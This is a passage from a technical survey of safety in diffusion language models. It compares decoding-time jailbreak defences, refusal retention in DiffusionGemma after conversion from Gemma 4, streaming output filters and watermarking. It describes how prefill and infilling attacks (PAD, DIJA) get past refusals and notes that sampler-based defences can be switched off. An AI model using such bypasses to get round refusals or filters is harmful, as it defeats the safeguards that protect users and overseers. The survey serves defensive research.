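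The paper bases its claim to steer text towards "provably safe regions" on this identity. The identity is exact, but it assumes a perfect denoiser, a complete division of the training data into safe and unsafe texts, and the true value of $\beta$, none of which is available for a large language model.

### What the sampler computes instead

The practical version estimates $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ from about 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts, each weighted based on how likely masking it is to produce the current text. Yusuf and colleagues let a mismatch with the current text reduce a reference's weight without eliminating the reference. An exact calculation would give zero weight to any reference that differs at even one visible token, and every reference would drop out within a few steps because the model is writing something new.

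The method compares the model's text with the references position by position, a limitation the paper only partly discusses. If the model writes a sentence from one of the references but starts it one token later, most positions no longer match. The references also do not depend on the user's request, so that one collection can be used for every prompt.

The true $\beta$ compares how unsafe the text looks with how safe it looks. Computing the safe part would require going through the safe training data at every step, so the method replaces it with a constant that the developer must tune. As a result, the sampler cannot distinguish text that specifically resembles the unsafe references from text that resembles almost everything.

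The adjusted probability of a word is

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto \frac{p^{\,1+\beta}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}^{\,\beta}},$$

which has the same form as the classifier-free rule, with $w = 1+\beta$ and the unsafe texts as the comparison to move away from. In the jailbreak tests, the adjustment was active only for about the first 18 of 64 steps. Yusuf and colleagues state that the result is "not a safety certificate".

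### Fewer harmful answers, and far fewer refusals

On toxic text openings, the method reduced the share of unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA's base model. It worked best when the references came from the same collection as the test prompts. With references from BeaverTails, LLaDA's share of unsafe continuations was 16.0%.

The next table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak, in percent, according to HarmBench's classifier. "SAD" stands for the Safety-Aware Denoiser, and "prompt alone" means the disguised request with no further attack.

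| Model and attack | No defence | SAD | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, prompt alone | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| LLaDA, PAD | 45.6 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 30.2 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 59.5 | 57.4 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Dream, prompt alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dream, PAD | 15.4 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Dream, DIJA | 61.7 | 54.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The method helped most against PAD on LLaDA and did little against DIJA, perhaps because DIJA's fixed text constrains each gap more tightly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Yusuf and colleagues report the best configuration for each defence.

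The method had a much larger effect on refusals. LLaDA refused 87.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts under normal decoding but 6.6% with the Safety-Aware Denoiser. Dream's refusals fell from 83.2% to 40.7%. HarmBench's classifier still found few harmful answers, so LLaDA seems to have replaced most refusals with harmless text on the topic, or with refusals that contained none of the phrases the researchers searched for.

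Llama Guard's ratings were less favourable in some tests. For example, LLaDA's unsafe rate on plain AdvBench requests rose from zero to 6% with the safety reminder. Yusuf and colleagues argue that the classifier may be reacting to a change in style, but they acknowledge that only human raters could rule out a real loss of safety.

The Safety-Aware Denoiser may lose refusals because of when it acts. Wang and colleagues found that refusal words peak within the first 8% of steps, about the first five of 64, and the denoiser is active throughout that period. If it disrupts the model's stock apology along with harmful openings, it removes a protection that was already working. An attacker might find it easier to turn harmless text on a dangerous topic into something useful than to get past a refusal.

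The method slows generation moderately. LLaDA generated 18% fewer responses per second when the method was active for 64 of 256 steps. On 100 toxic openings, the method increased MDLM's running time from 15 to 18 minutes and reduced its unsafe rate from 42% to 33%. A rival method that runs eight drafts in parallel and repeatedly favours the safer ones reduced the rate to 32%, but took 8.7 hours. Generating eight finished answers and filtering them took two hours and reduced the rate only to 38%.

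### Can a diffusion model correct itself?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model's ability to revise its text offers a unique opportunity for safety, but the usual samplers for LLaDA and Dream never revise a committed token. Random-token models can revise their tokens, but Cardei and colleagues ran their toxicity test on a masked model, and DiffuGuard and the Safety-Aware Denoiser were tested only on masked models.

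Running a masked model for more steps does not correct the harmful tokens it has already committed either. Lee and colleagues identified tokens in LLaDA's answers whose hidden states looked harmful when the model committed them. In successful jailbreaks, 80% still looked harmful 32 steps later. After 96 steps, 72% still did, as did 60% in failed jailbreaks. The tokens could not change, and the new text around them seldom changed how the network represented them.

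Correcting an unsafe answer therefore requires a separate procedure that reopens filled positions. In Lee and colleagues' defence, a small classifier reads the hidden states after the first block of 32 tokens. If it detects an unsafe answer, the sampler remasks the whole block and 80% of the user's prompt. The model then fills in both, while a second mechanism steers its activations towards refusal. On JailbreakBench, the complete defence reduced DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 85.5% to 63.4%. Without remasking the prompt, the rate was 82.0%. On Dream, the complete defence did not reduce DIJA's success rate.

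Most of the correction on LLaDA thus depends on hiding the user's request from the model. In a test on Dream, remasking the entire prompt instead of 60% of it cut DIJA's success rate from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But the refusal rate does not measure whether the model's responses addressed the original requests. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the model has to predict most of the prompt before it can respond.

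Timing is another difficulty, because checks work best early, when most of the text is still masked. On Dream, the DIJA attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through, and 76% when it came at the end. But Lee and colleagues found that the harmful signal in LLaDA is weak at first and grows as the text fills in. Waiting for one complete block is a compromise. The check and any repair added 19.5% to the computation, while checking after every block added 39.4% and gave a modest further gain.

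A model that can revise its own tokens, such as DiffusionGemma, would not need a special procedure to reopen them for editing. But revision can remove a refusal as well as a harmful word, so it improves safety only if something reliably favours the safer version.

### Who controls the sampler

All these defences are added to the sampling code, so anyone who runs an open model can avoid them by using the ordinary sampler, without training data or changes to the weights. Getting past A2D or Recovery Alignment would at least require an attack that works despite the training, or further training to undo it.

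This matters most for the defences' largest gains, which were against PAD and DIJA for DiffuGuard and against PAD for the Safety-Aware Denoiser. Both attacks put fixed text into the response, so the people best able to use them are those running the model themselves, who can also turn the defence off. A company that sells infilling is in a better position because it runs the sampler, and it could combine a decoding defence with a filter outside the model.

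## DiffusionGemma: does refusal survive conversion from an autoregressive model

A developer who converts a finished autoregressive model into a diffusion model might not have to teach it to refuse, because the original already does. DiffusionGemma is a good test of this because Google DeepMind started from the public, fully post-trained weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which already had refusal training. The conversion could still weaken refusals, either by changing the weights or by changing how the model uses them to generate text.

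### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Before the conversion, Gemma 4 could not denoise text at all. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the first training stage was supervised fine-tuning on damaged canvases. For each canvas, the procedure draws a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each of the 256 tokens with a random one with probability $t$. The network then predicts the original tokens, with the loss

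$$-\sum_{i=1}^{256} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t, z_t, H),$$

where $x_t$ is the damaged canvas, $z_t$ is the self-conditioning signal and $H$ is the stored prompt and earlier canvases, which are undamaged. This is where the network learned to use the words on both sides of a position.

Random tokens almost never form part of a harmful answer, so unless Google DeepMind added special examples, this stage never trains the network to refuse when harmful text is already on the canvas. Refusal training for masked models has the same gap.

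A moderate amount of this training was enough for the model to give good answers without thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. Thinking mode took much longer to recover because the reasoning often collapsed into loops at first. The second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, as described earlier.

Both stages together used less than 10% of Gemma 4's total training tokens. That is little training for learning a new way to generate text, but it could still have damaged the model's refusals, since Qi and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals with six gradient steps.

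DiffusionGemma's weights can also still write from left to right, as Gemma 4 does. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new decoding method. The report does so for ability, with these scores in percent:

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, thinking | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
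| Competition mathematics, no thinking | 80.0 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| Graduate-level science, thinking | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Graduate-level science, no thinking | 73.7 | 67.2 | 64.6 |
| Following precise instructions, thinking | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Following precise instructions, no thinking | 97.8 | 95.7 | 94.5 |

Most of the performance loss in mathematics and science comes from the decoding method when the model thinks before answering, and from the weights when it doesn't. Instruction following barely changed. Refusals could follow either pattern, but the report doesn't make this comparison for them.

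### What Google discloses about safety

The technical report has no section on safety. Its list of known limitations includes lower accuracy, short answers and occasional repeated words, but nothing about refusals. The report also doesn't describe the data for the first stage, so readers can't tell whether it included refusals of harmful requests.

Google's model card says the company ran automated and human tests for child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google tested the model without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations", few unjustified refusals and large improvements over Gemma 3. The card gives no figures for these results, no comparison with Gemma 4, and no results for jailbreaks, prefilling or infilling.

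The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is similarly brief about the parent model. Gemma 4's developers removed unsafe and toxic answers from the post-training data and took other, unspecified measures during training. Removing harmful answers is sensible, but it also removes examples that could teach a model to recover after a harmful opening, unless the developers deliberately add some back.

The two documents describe their safety results in nearly the same words, and DiffusionGemma's card refers to "all model sizes" although the model comes in only one, so it is hard to tell which statements are based on new tests of DiffusionGemma. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as undisclosed. The model had almost two million downloads in one month on its main distribution page.

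### Parent and child under the same attack

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a two-day hackathon in July 2026. Participants gave 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to DiffusionGemma, Gemma 4 and the older Gemma 2 27B, and made the responses start with a compliant opening. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful content).

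DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were both vulnerable, with similar average scores, while Gemma 2 resisted much better. Without fixed text, DiffusionGemma refused almost all the requests, so its ordinary refusals seem to have largely survived the conversion. The parent model already had the weakness to prefilling. The participants concluded that safety training matters more here than architecture. In their other tests, text placed in the middle or at the end of the canvas also led DiffusionGemma to answer requests it otherwise refused, often even when the model was free to overwrite that text.

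The study was small, and the participants warn against treating it as a systematic evaluation. They ran each test once. A second judge ranked the attacks in the same order but gave different scores. With 60 requests, a drop of five percentage points in the refusal rate would mean three fewer refusals, so the conversion could have weakened refusals moderately without anyone noticing.

DiffusionGemma and its parent, Gemma 4, are similarly weak to prefilling, which is fairly good evidence that diffusion did not cause the weakness. The contrast with Gemma 2 is weaker evidence about safety training, because Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 differ in many other ways. For example, only Gemma 4 has a thinking mode. If a fixed opening makes it skip its reasoning, it loses a chance to notice that a request is harmful.

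*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) also complicates the idea that Gemma 2 simply had stronger safety training. In its automated search for jailbreak prompts, Gemma 4 had the lowest attack success rate, at 12.3%, compared with about 19% for Gemma 2 and 33.7% for Gemma 3. Gemma 4 may be better at declining a request but worse at recovering once its answer has begun, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' account of shallow refusals.

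### Dream and other converted models

Dream was also converted from an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5, but it provides little evidence about whether existing refusals survive conversion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Dream's base version, which had been converted but not instruction-tuned, answered most harmful requests, while the tuned version almost always refused. Dream therefore learned most of its refusals after the conversion.

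A converted model can refuse as reliably as its autoregressive relative. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) measured how often models responded unsafely to plain StrongREJECT requests. The rate was 8.0% for Qwen2.5's chat model, compared with 1.9% for Dream and 7.0% for Fast-dLLM v2, both converted from Qwen2.5. The gap between Qwen2.5 and Fast-dLLM v2 is only about three requests out of 313.

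They also found that both converted models share with Qwen2.5 many of the internal components most closely tied to refusal. In Dream's case, the overlap can't simply be refusal behavior that survived conversion, since the base version seldom refused. More likely, Qwen2.5 learned to recognize harmful subjects during pretraining, and later instruction tuning built refusals on the same features in both models.

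If refusals depend on inherited features, a conversion that preserves those features might preserve the refusals too. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, developed such a method for turning Qwen3 models into masked diffusion models. They keep a frozen copy of the parent and give it the undamaged text, while the child sees the text with some tokens masked. The training loss is

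$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\left(1 - \cos\left(h^{\text{child}}_\ell, h^{\text{parent}}_\ell\right)\right),$$

averaged over positions, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ of $N$. The second term is zero when the child's hidden states point in the same directions as the parent's. With $\lambda = 10$, the term raised the share of HumanEval programming problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved in ten attempts from 31.1% to 40.5%. Peng and colleagues could also freeze the word embeddings and the feed-forward layers, training only the rest of the network, without reducing quality.

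The reported results cover only programming, so the effect on refusals is unknown. The training data was for coding and probably contains few harmful requests, and the loss keeps the converted model close to the original only on text that appears in training. An obvious extension would be to add harmful requests with refusals to the training data.

Even a diffusion model that perfectly reproduced its autoregressive parent's hidden states would also reproduce the parent's shallow refusals. Because those states depend only on the text to the left, the diffusion model would also have no example to follow when harmful text appears to the right of a gap.

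### What writing in blocks preserves

DiffusionGemma also keeps part of its parent's reading order. It writes its canvases one after another, so the probability of a response made of canvases $c_1, \dots, c_K$ to a request $x$ is

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

DiffusionGemma generates text autoregressively, but in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, instead of single tokens. If the first canvas is a refusal, the next one is conditioned on that refusal, just as the next token is in Gemma 4. A finished canvas never changes, so a service can check it before showing it to the user or letting the model continue.

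Because of the same structure, DiffusionGemma also has the weakness of its autoregressive parent model. If harmful text gets into a finished canvas, the model can't revise it, and the next canvas may continue the answer.

DiffusionGemma generates short answers almost entirely within one canvas, where it can fill in tokens in any order. With thinking turned off, its answers average 239 tokens on the instruction-following test and 298 on school mathematics. Refusals are usually shorter, so the order of the canvases rarely affects how they form.

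Thinking changes this because the model reasons before it answers, which makes the response longer. On school mathematics, the average response rises to 883 tokens, or at least four canvases. The model could then finish the canvas containing its decision to refuse before it begins the answer. This could make refusals more stable, but Google has published no safety results comparing the model with and without thinking.

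### How sequential DiffusionGemma is in practice

The sampler can accept tokens in any order within a canvas, but the trained model may still tend to write from left to right. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, tested this by recording the round in which the sampler first accepted each token. They used 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task and ran each prompt five times, for 600 responses.

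Their main measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order in which tokens appear in the text with the order in which the sampler accepted them. It is 1 for strict left-to-right writing, 0 if position and timing are unrelated, and −1 for strict right-to-left writing. The sampler often accepts many tokens in one round, so the table also shows how often it accepted two tokens from the same answer in the same round. The shares for "left first" and "right first" are approximate values derived from the other reported figures.

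| Task | Kendall's tau | Left token first | Same round | Right token first | Tokens accepted per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 25.5 |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 41% | 49% | 10% | 23.0 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 68% | 19% | 13% | 19.8 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 68% | 11% | 21% | 12.6 |
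| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 13% | 72% | 15% | 8.5 |

Except in structured data, DiffusionGemma clearly tends to write from left to right. The tendency is stronger across larger blocks of text. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens of mathematics answers into bins and noted when each bin received its first token, tau rose from 0.59 for bins of four tokens to 0.91 for bins of 64. The model therefore moves through the canvas roughly in reading order, but fills in nearby words together or out of order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* also describes the model writing code out of order and correcting text it wrote earlier.

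The sampler withdrew at least one accepted token in 380 of the 600 responses, with an average of 7.5 withdrawals per response. The results for order were similar in the responses without withdrawals, so withdrawals don't explain the pattern.

Asaria and colleagues had to exclude the end-of-text tokens that pad the unused part of a canvas when they calculated tau. The sampler accepts those tokens first, so including them pushed tau to about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. The answer's approximate length is therefore set before most of its words. Since refusals tend to be short, early padding might be one of the first signs of a refusal, but a short harmless answer would produce it too.

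None of the tasks involved harmful requests, so the study doesn't show when refusal words appear. Open-ended requests are probably the closest match. In answers to those, the word nearer the start of the text usually appeared before the word further along, which suggests that a refusal at the start of an answer would often appear before the rest. But in about a fifth of word pairs the order was reversed, so a safety tool can't rely on this.

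At almost 13 tokens per round, the sampler could accept a one-sentence refusal in two rounds. Wang and colleagues' decoding rule for LLaDA acts only after a refusal signal has lasted three steps, so it would need a different design for a model this fast.

### A matched test of refusal

To measure how much refusal the conversion cost, a researcher could give the same harmful requests to Gemma 4, to DiffusionGemma writing from left to right, and to DiffusionGemma with its usual sampler. If $U$ is the share of unsafe responses in each case, the total change splits into two parts:

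$$U_{\text{diffusion}} - U_{\text{Gemma 4}} = \left(U_{\text{left-to-right}} - U_{\text{Gemma 4}}\right) + \left(U_{\text{diffusion}} - U_{\text{left-to-right}}\right).$$

The first part is the effect of the new weights, and the second is that of the new decoding method on those weights. By the same calculation, the weights account for 4.1 points of the 19.2-point loss on mathematics with thinking, and decoding accounts for 15.1. The split can't be used to measure how diffusion sampling would affect Gemma 4's original weights, because those can't denoise.

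Further training of any kind might weaken refusals, even if it doesn't teach a model to denoise. To check for this, the experiment needs a fourth model, a version of Gemma 4 trained from left to right on the data that Google DeepMind used for the conversion. The data is not public, so only Google DeepMind could build this model. The company could also test the checkpoint between the two training stages to see whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning weakened refusals more. Outside researchers could run the full experiment on a smaller open model that they convert themselves.

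The requests should include plain ones, ordinary jailbreaks that change only the request, and prefilled openings. XSTest's safe prompts would show whether the conversion made the model refuse too much. To keep the comparison fair:

- The prefilled text should be identical for every model and come after an empty thinking section. DiffusionGemma should receive it as finished text before the canvas, since Gemma 4 can read it only from the left.
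- Each test should run with thinking on and off, because the conversion affected ability so differently in the two modes.
- Infilling attacks need a separate score, since neither left-to-right model can receive them in the same form.
- The judge should rate only what the model added. It should also assess whether the content is harmful, as *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that counting every non-refusal as a success at least doubled the apparent harm.
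- Broken answers need their own count, because DiffusionGemma sometimes repeats a word endlessly.

Since every model receives the same requests, the most useful numbers are how many requests Gemma 4 refuses but DiffusionGemma answers harmfully, $b$, and how many go the other way, $c$. With $n$ requests, the net change is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

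Suppose the conversion loses 20 refusals and gains four across 400 requests. The net loss is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is unlikely to be chance. At the same rates, the hackathon's 60 requests would show about three refusals lost and one or none gained, which could easily be chance.

The result would also help developers choose a remedy. If the new weights cause most of the loss, they could add more refusals to the conversion data. If decoding causes it, they could train on partly harmful canvases, as A2D and Recovery Alignment do for masked models. A service could also have DiffusionGemma write left to right for risky requests, though this would be slower.

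## Output filters: moderating text that arrives out of order

A company that runs a diffusion model can supplement the model's own refusals by checking its output with a separate classifier and withholding anything the classifier flags. Companies already do this with autoregressive models. Many of these classifiers have to judge incomplete text because users expect to see words as the model writes them.

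### Scoring text as it is written

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming filter as a function of the request $x$, the tokens so far $y_{<t}$ and the newest token $y_t$:

$$(r_t, a_t) = f(x, y_{<t}, y_t).$$

The verdict $r_t$ is safe or unsafe, and the action $a_t$ is to continue or block. The first unsafe verdict ends the response. The filter has to produce each verdict without access to the text that comes next.

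The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen team's filter, which rates each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To train it, the team had to find where each unsafe or controversial response first went wrong. They cut the response off after each token and had several language models finish it. A token counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the finished versions were unsafe or controversial and another model, shown only the text up to that point, agreed. The first such token and all later ones got the same label as the whole response. The filter acts only when it flags two tokens in a row, so one wrong rating does not end a response.

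On English responses, the largest streaming version averaged an F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a version that reads the finished response. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the filter flags.) In 813 responses where people had marked the first bad sentence, the filter's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the filter caught the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

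The streaming version reuses its work on earlier tokens, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A filter that has to start over each time does much more. If it rereads all the text so far after every 32 tokens of a 1,024-token response, it processes 16,896 tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the response.

Anthropic's filters for Claude target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys current filters, the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presented that version, found that adding training examples on harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%. This is likely because a classifier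 with fewer false alarms can use a stricter threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5% of the computation of the older design. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, reads the hidden states that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the response together with the request. In a month-long trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The drop from 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. People paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, a difference that could be chance.

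Training the probe on incomplete text raised another problem because each label applies to a whole response. If two responses open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$, then weight each position's loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. Positions with low scores contribute little to the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the weapon appears.

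### A canvas without a stable beginning

These methods assume that text grows only at its end. On an open DiffusionGemma canvas, any token can change between steps. If the tenth token changes, a left-to-right classifier has to recompute its scores from that position on, so it loses most of the savings from reusing earlier work. The Qwen team's training labels also stop making sense, because the first unsafe token in reading order may be one of the last that the model settles. Averaging over 16 neighbouring positions would mix real words with noise.

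At each step, a filter could read either the canvas or the model's current draft. The canvas has a random token at every position the sampler has not accepted, whereas the draft has the most likely token at each position. The draft is the better choice because the user receives the last draft.

Early drafts can still be wrong. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* follows one arithmetic problem in which the draft answer changed from −1 to −15 to the correct −25 within five steps. A draft could change from harmful to harmless in the same way, or from harmless to harmful. Words can also settle out of order. If "mix bleach with ammonia" settles before the "Never" in front of it, a filter that checks the text too early will flag a safety warning.

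Drafts also have an advantage, because they extend to the end of the canvas. An autoregressive filter has to predict what comes next, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains one to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are. DiffusionGemma's draft already contains the model's own prediction of the continuation. How well an early draft predicts a harmful answer is unknown.

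### Response, canvas or step

A service could run its filter on the finished response, on each finished canvas, or on the draft at every denoising step. No published tests appear to compare all three, so the comparison here is inferred from DiffusionGemma's published speeds.

At 1,500 tokens per second, a 256-token canvas takes 0.17 seconds. Counting passes gives nearly the same answer, since 12 steps of 13.56 milliseconds each take 0.163 seconds. Let $K$ be the number of canvases, $N$ the steps per canvas, $t$ the time per step and $c$ the time per classifier call. If the model waits for each verdict, the first words reach the user after

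$$KNt + c \;\text{(response)}, \qquad Nt + c \;\text{(canvas)}, \qquad N(t+c) \;\text{(step)}.$$

For a response of six full canvases, and a classifier that takes as long as one DiffusionGemma step, the results are:

| When the filter runs | Delay before the first words | Classifier calls | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole response | 0.99 s | 1 | Finished text |
| After each canvas | 0.18 s | 6 | Finished text that may stop mid-sentence |
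| After each step | 0.33 s | 72 | Drafts that may be incoherent or about to change |

Waiting for the canvas to finish before filtering it adds only the classifier's own 0.014 seconds, because the text is not final until then anyway. The service could hide even that delay. DiffusionGemma normally stops when two drafts in a row are identical, so the filter could start on the first of them, which already contains the final text.

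The same policy would cause a more noticeable delay with an autoregressive model. Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second on the same hardware without speculative decoding, so 256 tokens take 1.25 seconds. In 0.17 seconds it writes about 35 tokens, or a sentence or two. *SentGuard* (2026) filters autoregressive output in pieces of about that size, buffering text and checking it sentence by sentence. Checking each canvas would delay DiffusionGemma's text by a similar amount, but each check would cover about seven times as much text.

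Checking every step mainly saves computation on harmful requests. If the filter detects a harmful answer at the first step instead of the twelfth, the service saves 11 steps, or 0.15 seconds. The user is no safer, because the service would have withheld the canvas either way.

More calls also create more chances for a false alarm. If each call wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text, and the errors were independent, the filter would stop 0.1% of harmless six-canvas responses with one check, 0.6% with six and about 7% with 72. The real increase would probably be smaller because successive drafts share most of their words, though early drafts could be harder to judge. Requiring a flag on two drafts in a row would reduce false alarms, as the Qwen team does by requiring flags on two tokens in a row.

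The number of calls varies widely by task. The next table uses average lengths and times from the technical report to estimate the number of checks.

| Task | Tokens | Generation time | Canvas checks | Step checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, no thinking | 298 | 0.15 s | 2 | 12 |
| Following precise instructions, thinking | 1,464 | 1.07 s | 6 | 96 |
| Competition mathematics, thinking | 6,445 | 4.72 s | 26 | 366 |
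| Competitive programming, thinking | 11,622 | 12.23 s | 46 | 915 |

For short answers, the service could check the finished response. That may also work for some long responses, since much of their length is reasoning. If the service hides the reasoning, the user has to wait for it anyway, and holding back the answer until it is complete may add only a canvas or two to the wait. (Monitoring the reasoning itself is a separate problem.) Checking each canvas helps most when the visible answer is long.

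These speeds are for a machine serving one request at a time. With many users, the wait for each canvas would be longer.

### Where one canvas ends and the next begins

Filters built for autoregressive output should need little modification to check finished canvases, which arrive in order and never change. The main difficulty is at the boundaries between canvases. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) studies filters that look for forbidden patterns in text released in chunks, and points out that a filter cannot take back a chunk after releasing it. The filter therefore has to check each chunk together with the preceding text before releasing it.

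Even then, the end of a chunk can be ambiguous. If a rule forbids the word "grape" and a canvas ends with those letters, the next canvas might begin with "fruit", making the word "grapefruit". Frost's system tracks which matches are certain and which could still change. It made no errors in about 200,000 test cases that split text in different places, so 256-token canvases should pose no special problem. Those tests show that the system applies its rules consistently, but not that such rules catch harmful answers. A harmful passage can also begin harmlessly in one canvas and become recognizable only in the next, after the user has seen the first part.

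A probe that takes little compute, like Anthropic's, may also work on finished canvases. It could use the hidden states from DiffusionGemma's left-to-right pass over each one. The model normally skips this pass for the last canvas, so the service would have to add it. For an answer that fits in one canvas, that is about one extra pass on top of a dozen.

### Tests during denoising

The closest experiments use a diffusion model's hidden states instead of its text. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) compares two probes trained on the same number of examples, one using the last denoising step and the other using the average over all steps. Its results indicate that the intermediate steps contain safety information that the last step lacks on most of the models tested. This is a reason to record those steps, but it doesn't show that a filter can decide early, because the average is available only once denoising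 has finished.

Lee and colleagues' defence decides early, but it rewrites LLaDA's answer rather than withholding it. Checking every block instead of only the first lowered DIJA's success rate from 59.3% to 52.6% and hardly changed refusals on XSTest. Early checks matter for this defence because an answer is easier to repair before most of the text is in place. A filter that only withholds text loses nothing by waiting until the text is complete. The stop signal in Jeung and colleagues' A2D and the audit in DiffuGuard also rely on the model's internal computations, so neither tests whether an outside classifier can classify a draft.

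*FlowGuard* (2026), a filter for image generators, is a more direct precedent. At a few early steps, it turns the model's noisy internal state into a rough picture, smooths it, and runs a classifier on it. It can stop generation if the picture looks unsafe. A text filter could likewise check one or two drafts per canvas instead of all twelve, but it would need training on drafts to learn which errors to ignore.

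A classifier that is itself a diffusion model might cope better with unfinished text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one from LLaDA. It hides some of the words in a response and predicts them twice, once with the response labelled unsafe and once with it labelled safe. The score for a response $r$ to a request $x$ is

$$s = \log p(r \mid x, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(r \mid x, \text{safe}),$$

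with each term estimated from the hidden words, and a positive score means unsafe. The classifier's average F1 on six benchmarks was 84.9, compared with 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 84.8 for WildGuard, another autoregressive filter.

Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts a little at a time. The autoregressive filters' scores often jumped to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while the LLaDA-based filter's score changed more gradually. A gradual change would be useful for drafts, where such phrases can appear before the words that explain them. But the prompts grew from left to right and contained no wrong words, so the test does not show how the filter would handle a real draft. Running the filter at every step also takes a lot of compute. By default it uses three random maskings for each label, or six passes per verdict, so checking all twelve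 drafts of a canvas would take 72 passes, six times as many as DiffusionGemma needs to write the canvas.

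## Watermarks and detectors for text written out of order

An output filter can stop a text only before the user receives it. Afterwards, a teacher or an editor may want to know whether a language model wrote it. A watermark can show this if the company running the model built one into the sampler. The sampler then leaves a statistical pattern in its choice of words, which a detector with the secret key can test for. The standard watermark depends on generating text from left to right, so researchers have had to redesign it for diffusion models.

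### Green lists and the z-score

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the standard method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses a token, a hash function combines the preceding token with the secret key, and the result seeds a random number generator. The generator puts a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half, on a green list and the rest on a red list. The sampler then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. With $\delta = 2$, this multiplies each green token's probability by about 7.4 before rescaling.

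The detector doesn't need the model. It recomputes each green list from the key and the preceding token, then counts how many tokens are green. For a text with $T$ tokens, $g$ of them green, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test as

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones. If the detector counts 80, the excess is 30, the denominator is about 6.1, and $z$ is about 4.9. Under the normal approximation, an unmarked text has about a one in two million chance of scoring this high. The exact binomial calculation gives about one in 450,000, so the approximation somewhat understates the risk of a false accusation. Several studies count a text as watermarked when $z$ is above 4.

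### When the preceding word is still a mask

A diffusion model often chooses a token before the preceding token, which determines the green list, has been committed. In the earlier example, the sampler wrote "Air scatters blue light more than red light" in four steps. Only "more" and "red" had a committed token directly before them when the sampler chose them. In the other six positions, the preceding token was still a mask, was chosen in the same pass or didn't exist. The sampler can't favour green tokens in those positions, so any that appear there are green by chance.

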